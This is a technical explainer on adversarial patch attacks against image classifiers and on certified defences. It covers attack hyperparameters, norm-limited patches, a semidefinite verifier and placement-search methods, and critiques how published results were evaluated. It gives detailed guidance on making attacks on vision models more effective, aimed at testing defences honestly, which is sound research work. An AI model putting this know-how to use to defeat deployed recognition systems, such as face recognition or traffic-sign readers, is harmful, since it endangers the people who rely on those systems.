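### Step size and number of steps

With a step size of 0.05, a pixel goes from black to white in 20 steps. Levine and Feizi allow 150, enough to cross the whole range seven times. The attack needs the extra steps because the best value for one pixel depends on the others, so a pixel that should be white at first may have to turn dark once its neighbours have changed.

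With too few steps, a gradient attack cannot produce some patch contents. Five steps of 0.05 move a pixel by at most 0.25. If the pixels start at random values, only about a quarter of them could reach white, even with a clear gradient.

Steps that are too small have the same effect. Levine and Feizi also ran an attack that changes every pixel of the image slightly, with 50 steps of 0.5/255, starting from the original image. That step size is sensible when the total change has to stay small. In a patch attack, a pixel would need 510 such steps to cross its full range, and 150 steps would move it by at most 0.29. A patch attack that used this step size and started from the original pixels would be much weaker than the threat set allows, so the defence would look better than it is.

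Confusing units can cause a similar mistake. Many programs rescale pixel values before passing them to the network, often dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.225. If the attacker takes steps of 0.05 on the rescaled values, each step is about 0.011 on the original scale, and moving a pixel across its full range takes 89 steps instead of 20.

Large steps cause a milder problem. On the 0-to-255 brightness scale of an ordinary image file, a step of 0.05 is about 13 levels. If the best value for a pixel is 0.52, the pixel may keep jumping between 0.50 and 0.55. One remedy is to halve the step size automatically whenever the loss stops rising, so that the attack can make large changes early and fine adjustments later. After four halvings, a step of 0.05 is about 0.003, which is less than one brightness level.

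### The loss and the target

Cross-entropy can give a very weak gradient when the model is confident in the correct label. If that label has a probability of 0.9999, the loss changes by only about 0.0001 for each unit of change in the label's score. Steps in proportion to the gradient then hardly change the patch, and the attack may run out of steps before the prediction changes. Steps that use only the gradient's sign avoid this unless the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. An attacker can also use the margin as the loss, which is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one. Its gradient does not shrink as the model becomes more confident.

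A subtler form of the same effect appears when a defended system combines many predictions. To attack their strip-voting defence, Levine and Feizi average the correct class's probability over all the strips and use −log of that average as the loss. Each strip's probability p changes at a rate of p(1 − p) with respect to its score for the correct class. This rate is 0.25 for an undecided strip with p = 0.5, but only 0.0001 for a confident one with p = 0.9999. If a patched pixel lies in both strips and lowering their probabilities requires opposite changes, the attack will almost always change the pixel in the direction that lowers the undecided strip's probability. The attack therefore changes the votes of undecided strips before it makes progress on confident ones, which is another reason to allow plenty of steps.

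The attacker can also aim for any wrong label or a specific one. An untargeted attack increases the loss for the correct label, while a targeted attack reduces the loss for a chosen wrong label. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) describes both and defends against the untargeted attack, since it is easier to carry out and so harder to stop.

The untargeted loss can fail to find a successful patch even when one exists. Suppose a model gives a picture of a dog probabilities of 0.90 for "dog", 0.09 for "wolf" and 0.01 for "toaster". The gradient of the untargeted loss pushes up the wrong labels in proportion to their current probabilities, so "wolf" gets nine times as much push as "toaster". But a small patch in the corner may be able to show something like a toaster without being able to make the dog look more like a wolf. A targeted attack on "toaster" could then succeed where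 the untargeted one stalls. Targeting every wrong label takes nine runs on CIFAR-10 but 999 on ImageNet, so an attacker might try only the few most promising labels on ImageNet.

Targeted attacks can also lead researchers to miscount results. If the attacker aims for "toaster" and the model answers "wolf", the attack has missed its target, but the model is still wrong. Counting such an image as robust would inflate attacked accuracy.

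Vision transformers divide an image into tiles and use attention weights to determine how much each tile draws on the others. An attacker can add a term to the loss that rewards attention to the tiles under the patch, which may provide a useful gradient when the classification loss gives almost none. A patch can draw high attention without causing a wrong answer, so testers still have to judge success by the system's final label.

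### The starting content

A gradient describes only how the attack's loss changes near the patch's current content. For some contents the gradient is exactly zero, so the attack cannot update the patch.

Suppose a patch has two pixel values, z₁ and z₂, and affects the model only through a unit with output max(0, z₁ + z₂ − 1.2). The label changes when this output exceeds 0.5. A white patch (both values at 1) gives 0.8, so a successful patch exists. But an attack that starts from mid-grey, with both values at 0.5, gets an output of 0. Small changes to the values leave the output at 0, so the gradient is zero and the patch stays the same for all 150 steps.

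A random start does better because the gradient is nonzero wherever z₁ + z₂ is greater than 1.2, which is 32% of the possible starting points. From any of these, the attack reaches white within 20 steps. One random start misses the successful patch 68% of the time, while ten independent starts all miss it only about 2% of the time (0.68¹⁰ ≈ 0.02). Adding steps would not help the starts that fail, because their gradient is zero and they never move.

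Real networks have many more units, so a gradient of exactly zero is less likely, but different starting points can still lead to different peaks in the loss. Starting only from the original pixels is particularly risky because the model usually classifies that image correctly with high confidence.

### Which result to keep

The loss is only a guide to whether the final answer is wrong, and the last patch content an attack produces is not always the best. An attack with a fixed step size can fool the model at step 90 but no longer fool it at step 150. Researchers who check only the last step would then count the image as robust.

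Keeping the patch content with the highest loss is better but can still miss a successful attack. In Levine and Feizi's defence, a strip votes for every class whose probability is at least 0.3, so it can vote for two classes at once. Suppose the patch touches eight strips, and the other 24 give 13 votes to the correct class and 11 to a rival. The attack finds two patch contents, and with either one, all the probability that the correct class loses in a touched strip goes to the rival.

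| Content | Correct class's probability in the touched strips | Sum | Final votes, correct to rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.31 in seven strips, 0.05 in one | 2.22 | 20 to 19 |
| B | 0.05 in six strips, 0.99 in two | 2.28 | 15 to 17 |

Content A has the lower sum and therefore the higher loss, but only content B makes the system give a wrong answer. An attacker who kept only the content with the highest loss would discard the successful patch.

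According to Levine and Feizi, the earlier attack by Chiang and colleagues kept the image with the highest loss. For their own defence, Levine and Feizi instead counted the actual votes after every step and recorded a patch only if the final label was wrong. The check adds very little computation, because the model has already produced the probabilities.

Against a detection defence, stopping at the first wrong label may be too early. The attacker needs a wrong label that raises no warning, and a patch that triggers the warning at step 40 may no longer trigger it at step 60. The loop should therefore continue until the patch produces a wrong label without a warning or the steps run out.

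### The settings behind published results

Chiang and colleagues used IFGSM to attack patch defences, but their paper does not give the number of steps, the number of starts or the step size. According to Levine and Feizi, the attacker picks a placement at random, runs IFGSM on the content there, and repeats this at many other random placements. In their own tests, Levine and Feizi used 80 random starts, 150 steps per start and a step size of 0.05, and drew the initial pixel values uniformly at random.

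Each random start thus draws a new placement as well as new content. In an attack on the whole image, 80 starts would be 80 attempts at the same problem, but here they cover about 76 different placements on average, if the draws are independent, and nearly all of them get only one attempt. In the two-pixel example, a single attempt fails 68% of the time even at a placement where a successful patch exists. When all 80 starts fail, the attacker cannot tell whether the placements were safe or the initial contents were unlucky.

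The attack still takes 12,000 steps per image (80 starts of 150 steps each). Each step classifies 32 strips, for a total of 384,000 strip predictions. An attacker could cut this to 96,000 by recomputing only the eight strips that the patch touches.

In the PatchGuard experiments, Xiang and colleagues chose five random placements, ran PGD for 500 steps at each with a rate of 0.05, and kept the best result. That is 2,500 steps per image, but more than three times as many steps per placement as in the attack described above. They limited the number of placements to save computation, and noted that trying every possible placement would make the attack stronger.

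PatchGuard uses this attack only on undefended models, to study why patches work, and evaluates its own defence by its certificate alone. With a patch covering 3% of the pixels, the undefended ImageNet model was wrong on 99.9% of images, so five placements were enough for that model. The experiment did not test whether five would be enough against a certified defence.

Researchers later reused all three numbers from the 80-start settings against detection defences that mask the image. They tested 500 images from each of three datasets and checked for a silent failure after every step. Their patches were 32, 64 and 96 pixels wide. The largest contains 27,648 values, compared with 75 in a 5 by 5 patch. A sign step changes every value at once, so crossing the pixel range still takes only 20 steps, but finding a combination of values that works may take longer.

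A researcher can easily test whether 150 steps are enough for such large patches by continuing the same runs to 300 steps on the same images. Since earlier successes still count, attacked accuracy can only fall or stay the same, and a clear fall would show that 150 steps were too few. The same test works for the number of starts.

Zhou and colleagues also used Levine and Feizi's procedure in their 2026 tests of MRCert, but their aim was to produce a set of patched images. They therefore kept one patched version of each of 500 images per dataset, whether or not the attack had succeeded. With patches 16 pixels wide, the undefended base model still correctly labelled 14.6% of the ImageNet images and 67.2% of the CIFAR-10 images. With 32-pixel patches, the figures were 0% and 0.8%. The 67.2% could depend heavily on the attack settings. The base model has no certificate, so a stronger attack might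 lower the figure slightly or bring it close to zero.

### How much a gradient attack can miss

Testing an attack on an undefended model is a useful way to check that the attack code works. With 5 by 5 patches on CIFAR-10, Chiang and colleagues reduced the accuracy of undefended networks from 66.5% to 0.4%. Failure on an undefended model suggests a mistake such as a wrong step size or a missing gradient. Success does not show that the same settings are strong enough for a defended system.

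Certified models allow a better test because the certificate limits how much further any attack could lower the accuracy. The table shows results for the networks that Chiang and colleagues trained with interval bounds. MNIST is a standard set of small images of handwritten digits.

| Test images and patch | Accuracy under IFGSM | Certified accuracy | Most that a better attack could remove |
|---|---|---|---|
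| MNIST, 2 × 2 | 93.9% | 91.6% | 2.3 points |
| MNIST, 5 × 5 | 66.1% | 62.0% | 4.1 points |
| CIFAR-10, 2 × 2 | 45.2% | 41.6% | 3.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 5 | 29.1% | 24.9% | 4.2 points |

Apart from sampling error in the 400 attacked images, changing the loss, steps, starts or placements could not have lowered any of these accuracies by more than about four points, so whatever settings the researchers used were good enough for these networks.

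This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to other models. Chiang and colleagues trained these networks to keep their interval bounds narrow, which limits how much a patch can change the output and probably also makes the loss easier to maximise. Gradient attacks can miss much more in other settings. Chiang and colleagues cite a 2019 study of non-patch attacks by Wang and colleagues, in which an attack guided by interval bounds found 47% more adversarial examples than a gradient-based one.

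## Norm budgets inside the patch

The attacks described so far may set any pixel in the patch to any value between 0 and 1. Only the patch's area and the rule that its pixels form one block limit the attacker. Levine and Feizi accept that such a patch may be plainly visible. A person still reads a stop sign correctly with a sticker on it, so a model that misreads the sign has made an error. Some researchers add a norm budget, which limits how far the pixels inside the patch may move from their original values.

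Attacks on the whole image need a norm budget, which limits how much the attacker may change the pixels. Li, Xie and Li (2020) point out in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, that an attacker who may change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. A small patch leaves most of the image unchanged, so the budget is optional for patch attacks.

### Why some researchers limit the pixel values

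One reason to limit the norm of the change inside a patch is to make the patch less conspicuous. People may notice a square of bright noise on a road sign before any camera records it, but they may miss a faint change. DorPatch, an attack on certified defences, has an L2 limit. A norm is only a rough guide to visibility, though, since the same change is easier to see on a clear sky than on gravel.

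A limit on pixel changes also makes proofs easier. In the interval-bound example, a unit that doubles a free pixel and subtracts 0.4 has an output between −0.4 and 1.6, so the verifier cannot determine whether the next step will replace it with 0. If the pixel starts at 0.5 and may change by at most 0.05, the output lies between 0.5 and 0.7. Because this range is positive, the next step leaves the output unchanged and does not loosen the bounds.

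The third, practical reason is that most verification software and most published benchmarks deal with norm limits on the whole image, and a norm-limited patch fits into the same framework.

A gradient attack needs only a small modification to respect the budget. Under an L-infinity limit ε, the attacker clips each pixel to within ε of its original value after every step. Under an L2 limit, the attacker first clips the values to between 0 and 1 and then measures the L2 norm of the total change. If the norm exceeds ε, the attacker multiplies the whole change by ε/norm. For example, a change of 0.1 in each of four pixels has an L2 norm of 0.2, so with a limit of 0.1, the attacker halves each pixel's change to 0.05. The step size also has to be smaller, because a sign step of 0.05 in these four pixels would use up the budget at once.

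### Results under different budgets

Two results can be ranked only if one threat set contains the other. The threat set for patches with free pixel values contains every norm-limited patch of the same size. A certificate against free patches therefore also covers norm-limited ones, but not the other way round. Any successful norm-limited patch also counts as a successful free patch.

Patch attacks and whole-image attacks can usually each produce images that the other cannot. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with a 5 by 5 patch can change 75 values by up to 1, while a whole-image attacker with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 can change all 3,072 values by up to about 0.03. Strip voting certifies 57.6% of images against the patch attacker. Li and colleagues list 40.06% as the best certified accuracy published by August 2022 against the whole-image attacker. Because the attacks differ, the higher percentage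 does not show that strip voting is more robust.

The same numerical limit can allow very different amounts of change under different norms. On an image with 784 pixels, an L-infinity limit of 0.1 allows a change with an L2 norm of up to √784 × 0.1 = 2.8, which is 28 times an L2 limit of 0.1.

### Patches as groups of pixels

The patch verifier by Nakagawa and colleagues uses an L2 budget. It divides the image into m groups of pixels that do not overlap, for example squares of 2 by 2. The attacker may change up to k groups, and the change within each has an L2 norm of at most ε. Write d = x′ − x for the whole change and d_g for the part of it in group g. The threat set consists of all images with values between 0 and 1 for which

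The attacker selects k of the m pixel groups. The perturbation d_g can have norm at most ε in each selected group and must be zero in every other group. Formally, ‖d_g‖ ≤ ε · G_g for every group g, where G_g is 1 if the group is selected and 0 otherwise, and G₁ + … + G_m = k.

G_g is 1 if the attacker has chosen group g. In the other groups the limit is zero, so the attacker cannot change anything there. The chosen groups need not be adjacent, so with k = 10 the threat set includes ten small squares scattered over the image.

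The main experiments use groups of four pixels and k = 1, and most set ε = 0.1. This is a small budget, as the following calculations, which are not in the paper, show. An attacker who spreads the change evenly can change each of the four pixels by 0.1/√4 = 0.05, or about 13 of the 255 brightness levels. If the attacker changes only one pixel, that pixel can change by 0.1. A patch with free pixel values can change all four by up to 1, which gives an L2 norm of 2, or 20 times the budget.

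### Turning the network into a semidefinite program

For an image with correct label y and a chosen wrong label t, the verifier looks for the largest possible value of

score of t − score of y

over the whole threat set. If the maximum is zero or less, no permitted change gives t a higher score than y. The networks in question use ReLU units, which replace negative values with 0. An exact calculation needs a yes-or-no variable for each unit (is its input positive?) and another for each group, and the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable.

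Nakagawa and colleagues remove the variables for the units by means of a known relaxation. The output v of a ReLU unit with input u satisfies three conditions:

v ≥ 0, v ≥ u and v(v − u) = 0.

The equation forces v to be either 0 or u, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. These conditions contain products of unknowns, which are hard to optimise over. The method therefore puts the number 1, the pixel values and the unit outputs into one vector and treats the table P of their pairwise products as the unknown, so that every condition is linear in the entries of P.

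For a single number v, the table of products holds 1, v, v again and a fourth entry w, which should equal v². Requiring this exactly would make the problem hard again. The relaxation requires only that P be positive semidefinite, which for this small table means w ≥ v², and adds an upper limit based on the known range of v. If v lies between 0 and 1.6, that limit is w ≤ 1.6v. At v = 0.8, w can therefore be anything from 0.64 to 1.28, although the true square is 0.64. The computed maximum may then be higher than any real image could reach, in which case the proof fails for some robust images.

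The yes-or-no choice of groups remains, so the result is a mixed-integer semidefinite program (MISDP). It models the patch exactly but the network only approximately. Nakagawa and colleagues compare their later approximations with it.

### Removing the choice of groups

To get rid of the remaining yes-or-no variables, the researchers replace the threat set with a larger one that has no such choice in it. They try three:

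- Full-Group allows a change of up to ε in every group at once: ‖d_g‖ ≤ ε for all g.
- The L2 relaxation ignores the groups and limits the whole change: ‖d‖ ≤ kε.
- Group-Lasso limits the sum of the changes over all groups: ‖d₁‖ + … + ‖d_m‖ ≤ kε.

Each of these sets must contain every permitted attack. To check this, take any permitted change d, which is zero outside k groups and has norm at most ε in each of those groups.

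1. No group has a norm above ε, so d belongs to the Full-Group set.
2. At most k terms of the sum are nonzero and none exceeds ε, so the sum is at most kε. The change therefore belongs to the Group-Lasso set.
3. The whole change is the sum of its parts, d = d₁ + … + d_m, if each part is padded with zeros. By the triangle inequality, the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, so ‖d‖ ≤ ‖d₁‖ + … + ‖d_m‖ ≤ kε. The change therefore belongs to the L2 set.

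Step 3 applies to every member of the Group-Lasso set, whether or not it was a permitted attack. This gives

original set ⊆ Group-Lasso set ⊆ L2 set.

In general, the Full-Group set neither contains the other two relaxed sets nor lies inside them. When k = 1, it contains both, because no part of a change can have a larger norm than the whole change.

Suppose that k = 1, ε = 0.1 and two groups change by 0.07 each. The sum is 0.14, so Group-Lasso excludes this change. Its L2 norm is 0.099, so the L2 relaxation includes it, and so does Full-Group. If the two groups change by 0.05 each, the sum is 0.1 and all three sets include the change, even though k = 1 is meant to limit the attacker to one group.

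Group-Lasso has to include that last change because the change is the average of two permitted attacks, one that changes only the first group by 0.1 and one that changes only the second. Any convex set that contains both attacks also contains their average. If we ignore the limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values, every change in the Group-Lasso set at k = 1 is an average of permitted ones, so no convex relaxation could be smaller.

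For larger k, both the Group-Lasso and L2 sets are bigger than they need to be. Group-Lasso lets the attacker put the whole budget of kε into one group, which the original rule forbids. Adding the Full-Group limit would prevent this. The L2 radius could be √k · ε instead of kε, because k separate changes of norm ε have a combined L2 norm of √k · ε. At k = 10, the radius would be about 3.2ε rather than 10ε.

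### Speed and tightness on very small images

The MISDP is too slow for ordinary images, so Nakagawa and colleagues compared running times on MNIST digits shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels. The networks had two hidden layers of 5 to 20 units and correctly classified between 44% and 53% of the digits.

| Units per hidden layer | MISDP | Full-Group | L2 | Group-Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.64 s | 0.161 s | 0.032 s | 0.036 s |
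| 10 | 22.95 s | 0.11 s | 0.06 s | 0.06 s |
| 15 | 77.88 s | 0.057 s | 0.055 s | 0.059 s |
| 20 | 115.84 s | 0.080 s | 0.074 s | 0.081 s |

Every relaxation took less than 3% of the MISDP's time, and most took far less. The software may explain part of the difference, since the researchers used one solver for the MISDP and another for the relaxations.

When k = 1, a verifier can find the exact optimum faster than with the MISDP by allowing changes in only one group, solving the resulting semidefinite program, and repeating this for each group. Under the paper's rule for leftover pixels, a 5 by 5 image has four square groups and a fifth group of the nine remaining pixels. If each program takes about as long as a relaxed one, the network with 10 units per layer would need roughly 0.3 seconds in total, compared with 22.95 seconds for the MISDP. Group-Lasso would then be about five times faster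 than this exact method, whereas it is hundreds of times faster than the MISDP.

The Group-Lasso program's advantage grows with the number of groups. A full-size MNIST image has 196 groups of 2 by 2 pixels, so one program replaces 196 separate ones. With k = 10, there are more than 10¹⁶ ways to choose the groups, too many to try them all.

The researchers measured the tightness of each relaxation by comparing its maximum with the MISDP maximum on 50 test images, using the network with 10 units per layer. At ε = 0.1, the maximum was higher than the MISDP maximum by an average of 0.34% under Group-Lasso, 20.76% under the L2 relaxation and 92.82% under Full-Group. At ε = 0.0001, the increases were 0.00%, 0.19% and 1.07%. This order matches the one expected from the inclusions for k = 1.

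The 0.34% is impressive, but it measures only the slack added by removing the choice of groups. The MISDP already contains whatever slack comes from relaxing the network, so its own maximum may be well above anything a real patch can achieve. The test also used only k = 1, the most favourable case for Group-Lasso.

### The comparison on full-size digits

The main experiment used 100 MNIST digits at their full size of 28 by 28 pixels and two fully connected networks. The smaller network has two hidden layers of 20 units each, and the larger has three of 100. The experiment included two versions of each network, one trained in the standard way and one trained adversarially, on images altered by a PGD attack. The table gives the share of images that each method verified at k = 1. Bounded MILP is an exact method with a time limit, while CROWN and CROWN-IBP compute approximate bounds layer by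 layer.

| Method | Smaller, standard (ε = 0.02) | Smaller, adversarial (ε = 0.1) | Larger, standard (ε = 0.02) | Larger, adversarial (ε = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-Lasso | 86% | 91% | 69% | 69% |
| L2 relaxation | 86% | 70% | 59% | 69% |
| Full-Group | 83% | 70% | 59% | 21% |
| Bounded MILP | 80% | 70% | 84% | 0% |
| CROWN | 79% | 47% | 84% | 4% |
| CROWN-IBP | 77% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's main result, the 91% cited earlier, comes from the smaller adversarially trained network. On the larger standard network, Group-Lasso did worse than two of the older methods, with 69% against 84%.

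These figures refer to more than one threat set. Those for the older methods are almost certainly for L-infinity attacks on the whole image. Nakagawa and colleagues describe these methods as norm-based without naming the norm, but they follow a benchmark by Li and colleagues. The benchmark's results page, *Deterministic Verification Approaches (for DNNs)*, covers networks of the same sizes and uses whole-image L-infinity attacks. Eleven of the twelve figures for the older methods match that page exactly and the other differs by one point, if the last column is compared with the benchmark's results for a radius of 0.1 instead of 0.3.

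Proving robustness against whole-image attacks is much harder. At k = 1, every change in the Group-Lasso set moves each pixel by at most ε, so it also belongs to the whole-image set, which also allows all 784 pixels to move by ε at the same time. On the smaller adversarially trained network, the benchmark's PGD attack had already reduced accuracy from 92% to 71%, so no valid proof against whole-image attacks could have covered more than 71% of the images. Bounded MILP proved robustness for 70%. The rise from 70% to 91% therefore comes from a weaker attacker, and the experiment does not show that Group-Lasso is the better verifier.

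The larger standard network gives more direct evidence, and it is unfavourable to Group-Lasso. In the benchmark, another exact method, AI2, verified 86% of images against whole-image attacks. All of those images are also safe from an attacker who can change only one group, yet Group-Lasso verified only 69% of images against that weaker attacker. If both studies used the same network and images, as seems likely from the matching figures, Group-Lasso missed at least 17 robust images out of 100. The loss must come from the relaxation of the network or from the solver. Enlarging the patch's threat set cannot explain it, because even the enlarged set lies inside the whole-image one.

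Nakagawa and colleagues argue that their method is especially useful on difficult images. At the computed maximum, the wrong label scored an average of 1.69 below the correct one for images that only Group-Lasso verified, compared with 10.94 for images that every method verified. But testing against a weaker attacker would produce the same pattern, because images that withstand a change to one group but not to the whole image probably have small margins too.

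The last column is hard to interpret. Its 4% for CROWN is the benchmark's result for a radius of 0.1, and the benchmark gives 0% for 0.3, so either the column has the wrong label or the older methods were tested at a smaller radius. Bounded MILP scored 0% because the benchmark allowed 60 seconds per image and counted unfinished calculations as failures.

The Group-Lasso figures also cover only one wrong label per image. Li and colleagues define certification as a proof against every wrong label, so a digit needs nine proofs. A 7 that no permitted change can turn into a 0 might still turn into a 1. Even a 7 that the network already misreads as a 1 counts as verified against 0, as long as 0 scores below 7. The share of images certified in the usual sense may therefore be lower than 91%, and cannot be higher.

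No gradient attack in the experiment provides an upper bound. The benchmark's 71% does not apply because its attack could change the whole image. Nakagawa and colleagues reconstruct images from the solutions of their relaxed problems, and one of these looks like a 0 drawn over a 2. Such an image is a real attack only if it changes a single group and the network mislabels it.

Both bounds would take little computation on the smaller network. Bounded MILP averaged 0.73 seconds per image on the whole-image problem for the adversarially trained version. Running it separately for each group, with only that group's four pixels free to change, should take no longer per run, so all 196 groups would need at most about two and a half minutes per image. An L-infinity limit of 0.1 inside each group would also cover the L2 limit of 0.1. A PGD attack on each group would give the matching upper bound.

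### Patches that cross the grid

Nakagawa and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed grid may not capture every patch. They do not include the short calculation needed to show how much the grid misses and how to fix this.

A 2 by 2 patch has 27 × 27 = 729 possible placements in a 28 by 28 image. Only 14 × 14 = 196 of these match a square in a grid of 2 by 2 squares. Another 364 line up with the grid in one direction and overlap two squares, and the remaining 169 line up in neither direction and overlap four. At k = 1, the original threat set allows changes in only one square, so it excludes patches that change all four of their pixels at 533 of the 729 placements, or 73%.

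Group-Lasso can cover them with a larger budget. Suppose that the patch has a total L2 norm of ε and overlaps four squares, with changes a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₄ in them. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ ≤ √4 · √(a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + a₄²) = 2ε.

If a patch with an L2 norm of at most ε overlaps four squares, the sum of its L2 norms in those squares is at most 2ε. If it overlaps two, the sum is at most √2 · ε. Both are within the Group-Lasso limit of 2ε for k = 2, so a Group-Lasso proof with k = 2 covers all 729 placements. A proof with k = 1 does not cover them all, because its limit is only ε. For example, if ε = 0.1 and the patch changes one pixel by 0.05 in each of four squares, its L2 norm is 0.1 but the sum is 0.2. The MISDP with k = 2 would not cover this patch either, since it allows changes in only two squares.

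The experiments include results for k = 10 but not for k = 2. With k = 10, on the smaller adversarially trained network, Group-Lasso verified 80% of images, Full-Group 70% and the L2 relaxation 66%. If ε was still 0.1, the Group-Lasso limit was 10 × 0.1 = 1. By the inequality above, that limit would cover a 2 by 2 patch at any placement if its total L2 norm were at most 0.5, or 0.25 per pixel when spread evenly. The 80% of images would then be verified against the one wrong label tested wherever the patch was placed, even with a patch five times as strong as the one in the headline experiment. A 2 by 2 patch with free pixel values can have an L2 norm of 2, and covering it at every placement would require a limit of 4.

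## How attacks search for a placement

A gradient attack at one placement tests only that placement, but robust accuracy depends on the most vulnerable placement in the whole image. Write L(P, z) for the loss with content z at placement P, and

V(P) = max over z of L(P, z)

for the highest loss that any content can reach there. The attacker wants the placement with the largest V(P), together with a content that attains it.

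The direct method optimises the patch content fully at every placement. A patch 20 pixels wide has 205 × 205 = 42,025 placements in a 224-pixel image, so at 150 steps each the attack would take 6.3 million steps per image. Practical searches save time by comparing placements using content that isn't fully optimised, such as a plain grey square or the attack's current content. Because L(P, z) can't exceed V(P), such a search may underrate a placement but can't overrate it. The search fails when this stand-in content does badly at a placement where better content would have succeeded.

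### Why gradients are a poor guide to placement

Pixel values can change gradually, but a patch moves by whole pixels, so the loss has no gradient with respect to placement unless the attacker allows fractional positions. Interpolation does this by blending neighbouring pixels, which also changes the patch's content. If a patch has black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting it half a pixel across the stripes turns it uniformly grey. For noisy patches, the gradient may therefore mostly reflect damage from blurring.

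Content that works at one placement often fails at another. Karmon and colleagues' squares stopped working after a shift of one pixel. In *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022) studied this on 1,000 face photographs. A patch optimised near an eye came to resemble a differently shaped eye, and one on an eyebrow resembled an eyebrow. When they tried finished patches at every permitted placement, the successful placements clustered around the original one. Smoother patterns still work after larger shifts. In a test of patches meant for printing, a shift of two pixels left the success rate against the face-recognition model FaceNet unchanged at 96.65%, and a shift of five pixels reduced it to 79.24%.

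The loss also has many local peaks across the image. In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) ran a short placement search 1,000 times on the same image and mapped where the patches ended up. Many of these final placements did not cause an error.

### Choosing the placement first

A fixed placement, such as a corner or the centre, takes the least computation because the attack optimises the patch's content only once. However, it can make a network seem much more robust than it is. Rao and colleagues attacked an ordinary network for German traffic signs with 8 by 8 patches on 32 by 32 images. The network's accuracy was 87.5% when the patch was always near the top left corner, but fell to 4.6% with random placements.

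Choosing placements at random requires one content optimisation per placement. The choice needs no information about the model and cannot get stuck in a local optimum, but it does not use earlier results, so a run that almost succeeded has no influence on the next placement.

An attack can spread the placements it tries evenly across the image by using a coarse grid. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) proposed the rectangular occlusion attack (ROA), which slides a grey rectangle across the image in steps of several pixels, keeps the placement with the highest loss and optimises the patch's content only there. For a 70-pixel patch moved in steps of five pixels across a 224-pixel image, the grid has 31 × 31 = 961 placements. Testing each one takes one forward pass (a single prediction by the model) and no gradients. An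 attacker can then refine the result by testing the 80 other placements within four pixels of the best one.

In *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, Li and Ji (2021) object that the best place for a grey square need not be the best place for an optimised patch. A grey square shows where hiding part of the image does the most damage, but an optimised patch can also add misleading features. The problem is probably worse for masking defences such as PatchCleanser. Their base models are trained on images with blanked squares, so a grey square may hardly change the loss anywhere.

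A saliency map can shorten the list of candidate placements by scoring each region by its influence on the prediction. A faster version of ROA uses the size of the gradient as this score to pick a few regions to test. In Li and Ji's experiments with 32-pixel patches on faces, using this shortlist instead of the full grid lowered the attack's success rate from 64.5% to 62.3% and cut the time to attack 470 test images from 249 seconds to 129 seconds.

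Segmentation-guided attacks outline the object and search mainly on it or around its edge. Such a search would miss Karmon and colleagues' patches, which worked in a corner well away from the object. An outline can also mark where patches may not go. Wei and colleagues locate 81 points on each face and forbid placements that cover the eyes, mouth and other features. Even so, 83% of their patches against FaceNet ended up between the eyebrows or on the forehead.

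### Moving the patch during the attack

Rao and colleagues update content and placement in turn. Their attack starts with random content at a random placement and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the loss and its gradient, and change each pixel of the patch by a sign step.
2. Shift the patch, with its new content, by two pixels up, down, left and right, and compute the loss each time.
3. Make the move with the highest loss, provided that this exceeds the loss from step 1. Otherwise stay.

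Trying all four directions raises the number of forward passes per step from one to five. Trying one random direction instead requires two.

The rule in step 3 has a flaw that Rao and colleagues do not discuss. It compares the loss from step 1, which was computed with the old patch content, with the losses from four trial moves, which use the new content. Suppose the old loss is 1.0, the new content would give 1.3 at the old placement, and moving left gives 1.1. The published algorithm moves the patch left because 1.1 exceeds 1.0, even though the old placement is better. One more forward pass, with the new content at the old placement, would prevent this.

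Each move also shifts the patch by only two pixels, so a patch that starts in an even row and an even column stays in even rows and columns, and that run can't reach about three quarters of the placements. Rao and colleagues also keep the patch off the central 10 by 10 pixels so that it doesn't hide the object. This rules out 289 of the 625 placements, and a patch at the top of the image can only reach the bottom by moving around the centre. Starting the search from many random placements compensates for both limits.

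Random search lets the patch make longer jumps. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack for someone who sees only the model's scores, not its gradients. The attack proposes a random change and keeps it only if the loss improves for the attacker. Four proposals in a row repaint a small square inside the patch, and the fifth moves the whole patch. The longest permitted shift starts at three quarters of the image width and shrinks steadily to zero. On an image 224 pixels wide, that is 168 pixels at the start and 84 halfway through.

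The shrinking shifts make sense because the patch's content and placement depend on each other. Early on, the content is crude and works about equally well in many places, so a long jump has a fair chance of being accepted. Later, the content is fitted to its surroundings, and almost any long jump would make the patch less effective. The attack therefore more or less settles on a region early, and if that region is a poor one, the only remedy is to restart the search.

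With 20-pixel patches and 10,000 queries per image, the attack succeeded on 87.8% of ImageNet images against a VGG network and 79.5% against a ResNet. Against VGG, half of the images needed at most about 430 queries. A white-box version of Rao's attack with 1,000 steps reached 98.3% and 82.2%. On the ResNet, using exact gradients raised the success rate by less than three percentage points, which suggests that the gradient attack often got stuck.

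Croce and colleagues also varied how often the attack moves the patch. Success against VGG was 87.5% when one proposal in ten changed the placement, 86.8% when half did, and 76.8% when nine in ten did. It makes sense to use most of the queries on content, because the content has 1,200 values and the placement has only two coordinates.

### Learning to propose placements

Li and Ji's attack, GDPA, trains a second neural network, called a generator, that takes an image and outputs both a placement and a content. One part of the generator produces two numbers, and the attack computes the horizontal and vertical position as

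position = tanh(output / β)

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and β is a constant that sets how quickly it approaches those limits. Interpolation makes the position differentiable, so training can adjust the whole generator by gradients to raise the target model's loss.

Once the generator is trained, each attack takes a single forward pass through it. Attacking the 470 face images took 2.76 seconds, compared with 249 seconds for ROA's full grid. These times exclude training, which the attacker must repeat for every new target model.

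GDPA can fail if β is poorly chosen. With 50-pixel patches on faces, it succeeded on 88.4% of images at β = 3,000. At β = 100, the patches stuck in the corners and success dropped to 15.6%. At β = 7,000, most patches stayed close to the centre, but success was still 87.9%. The centre is already a good placement in photographs cropped to the face, so the search added only half a percentage point.

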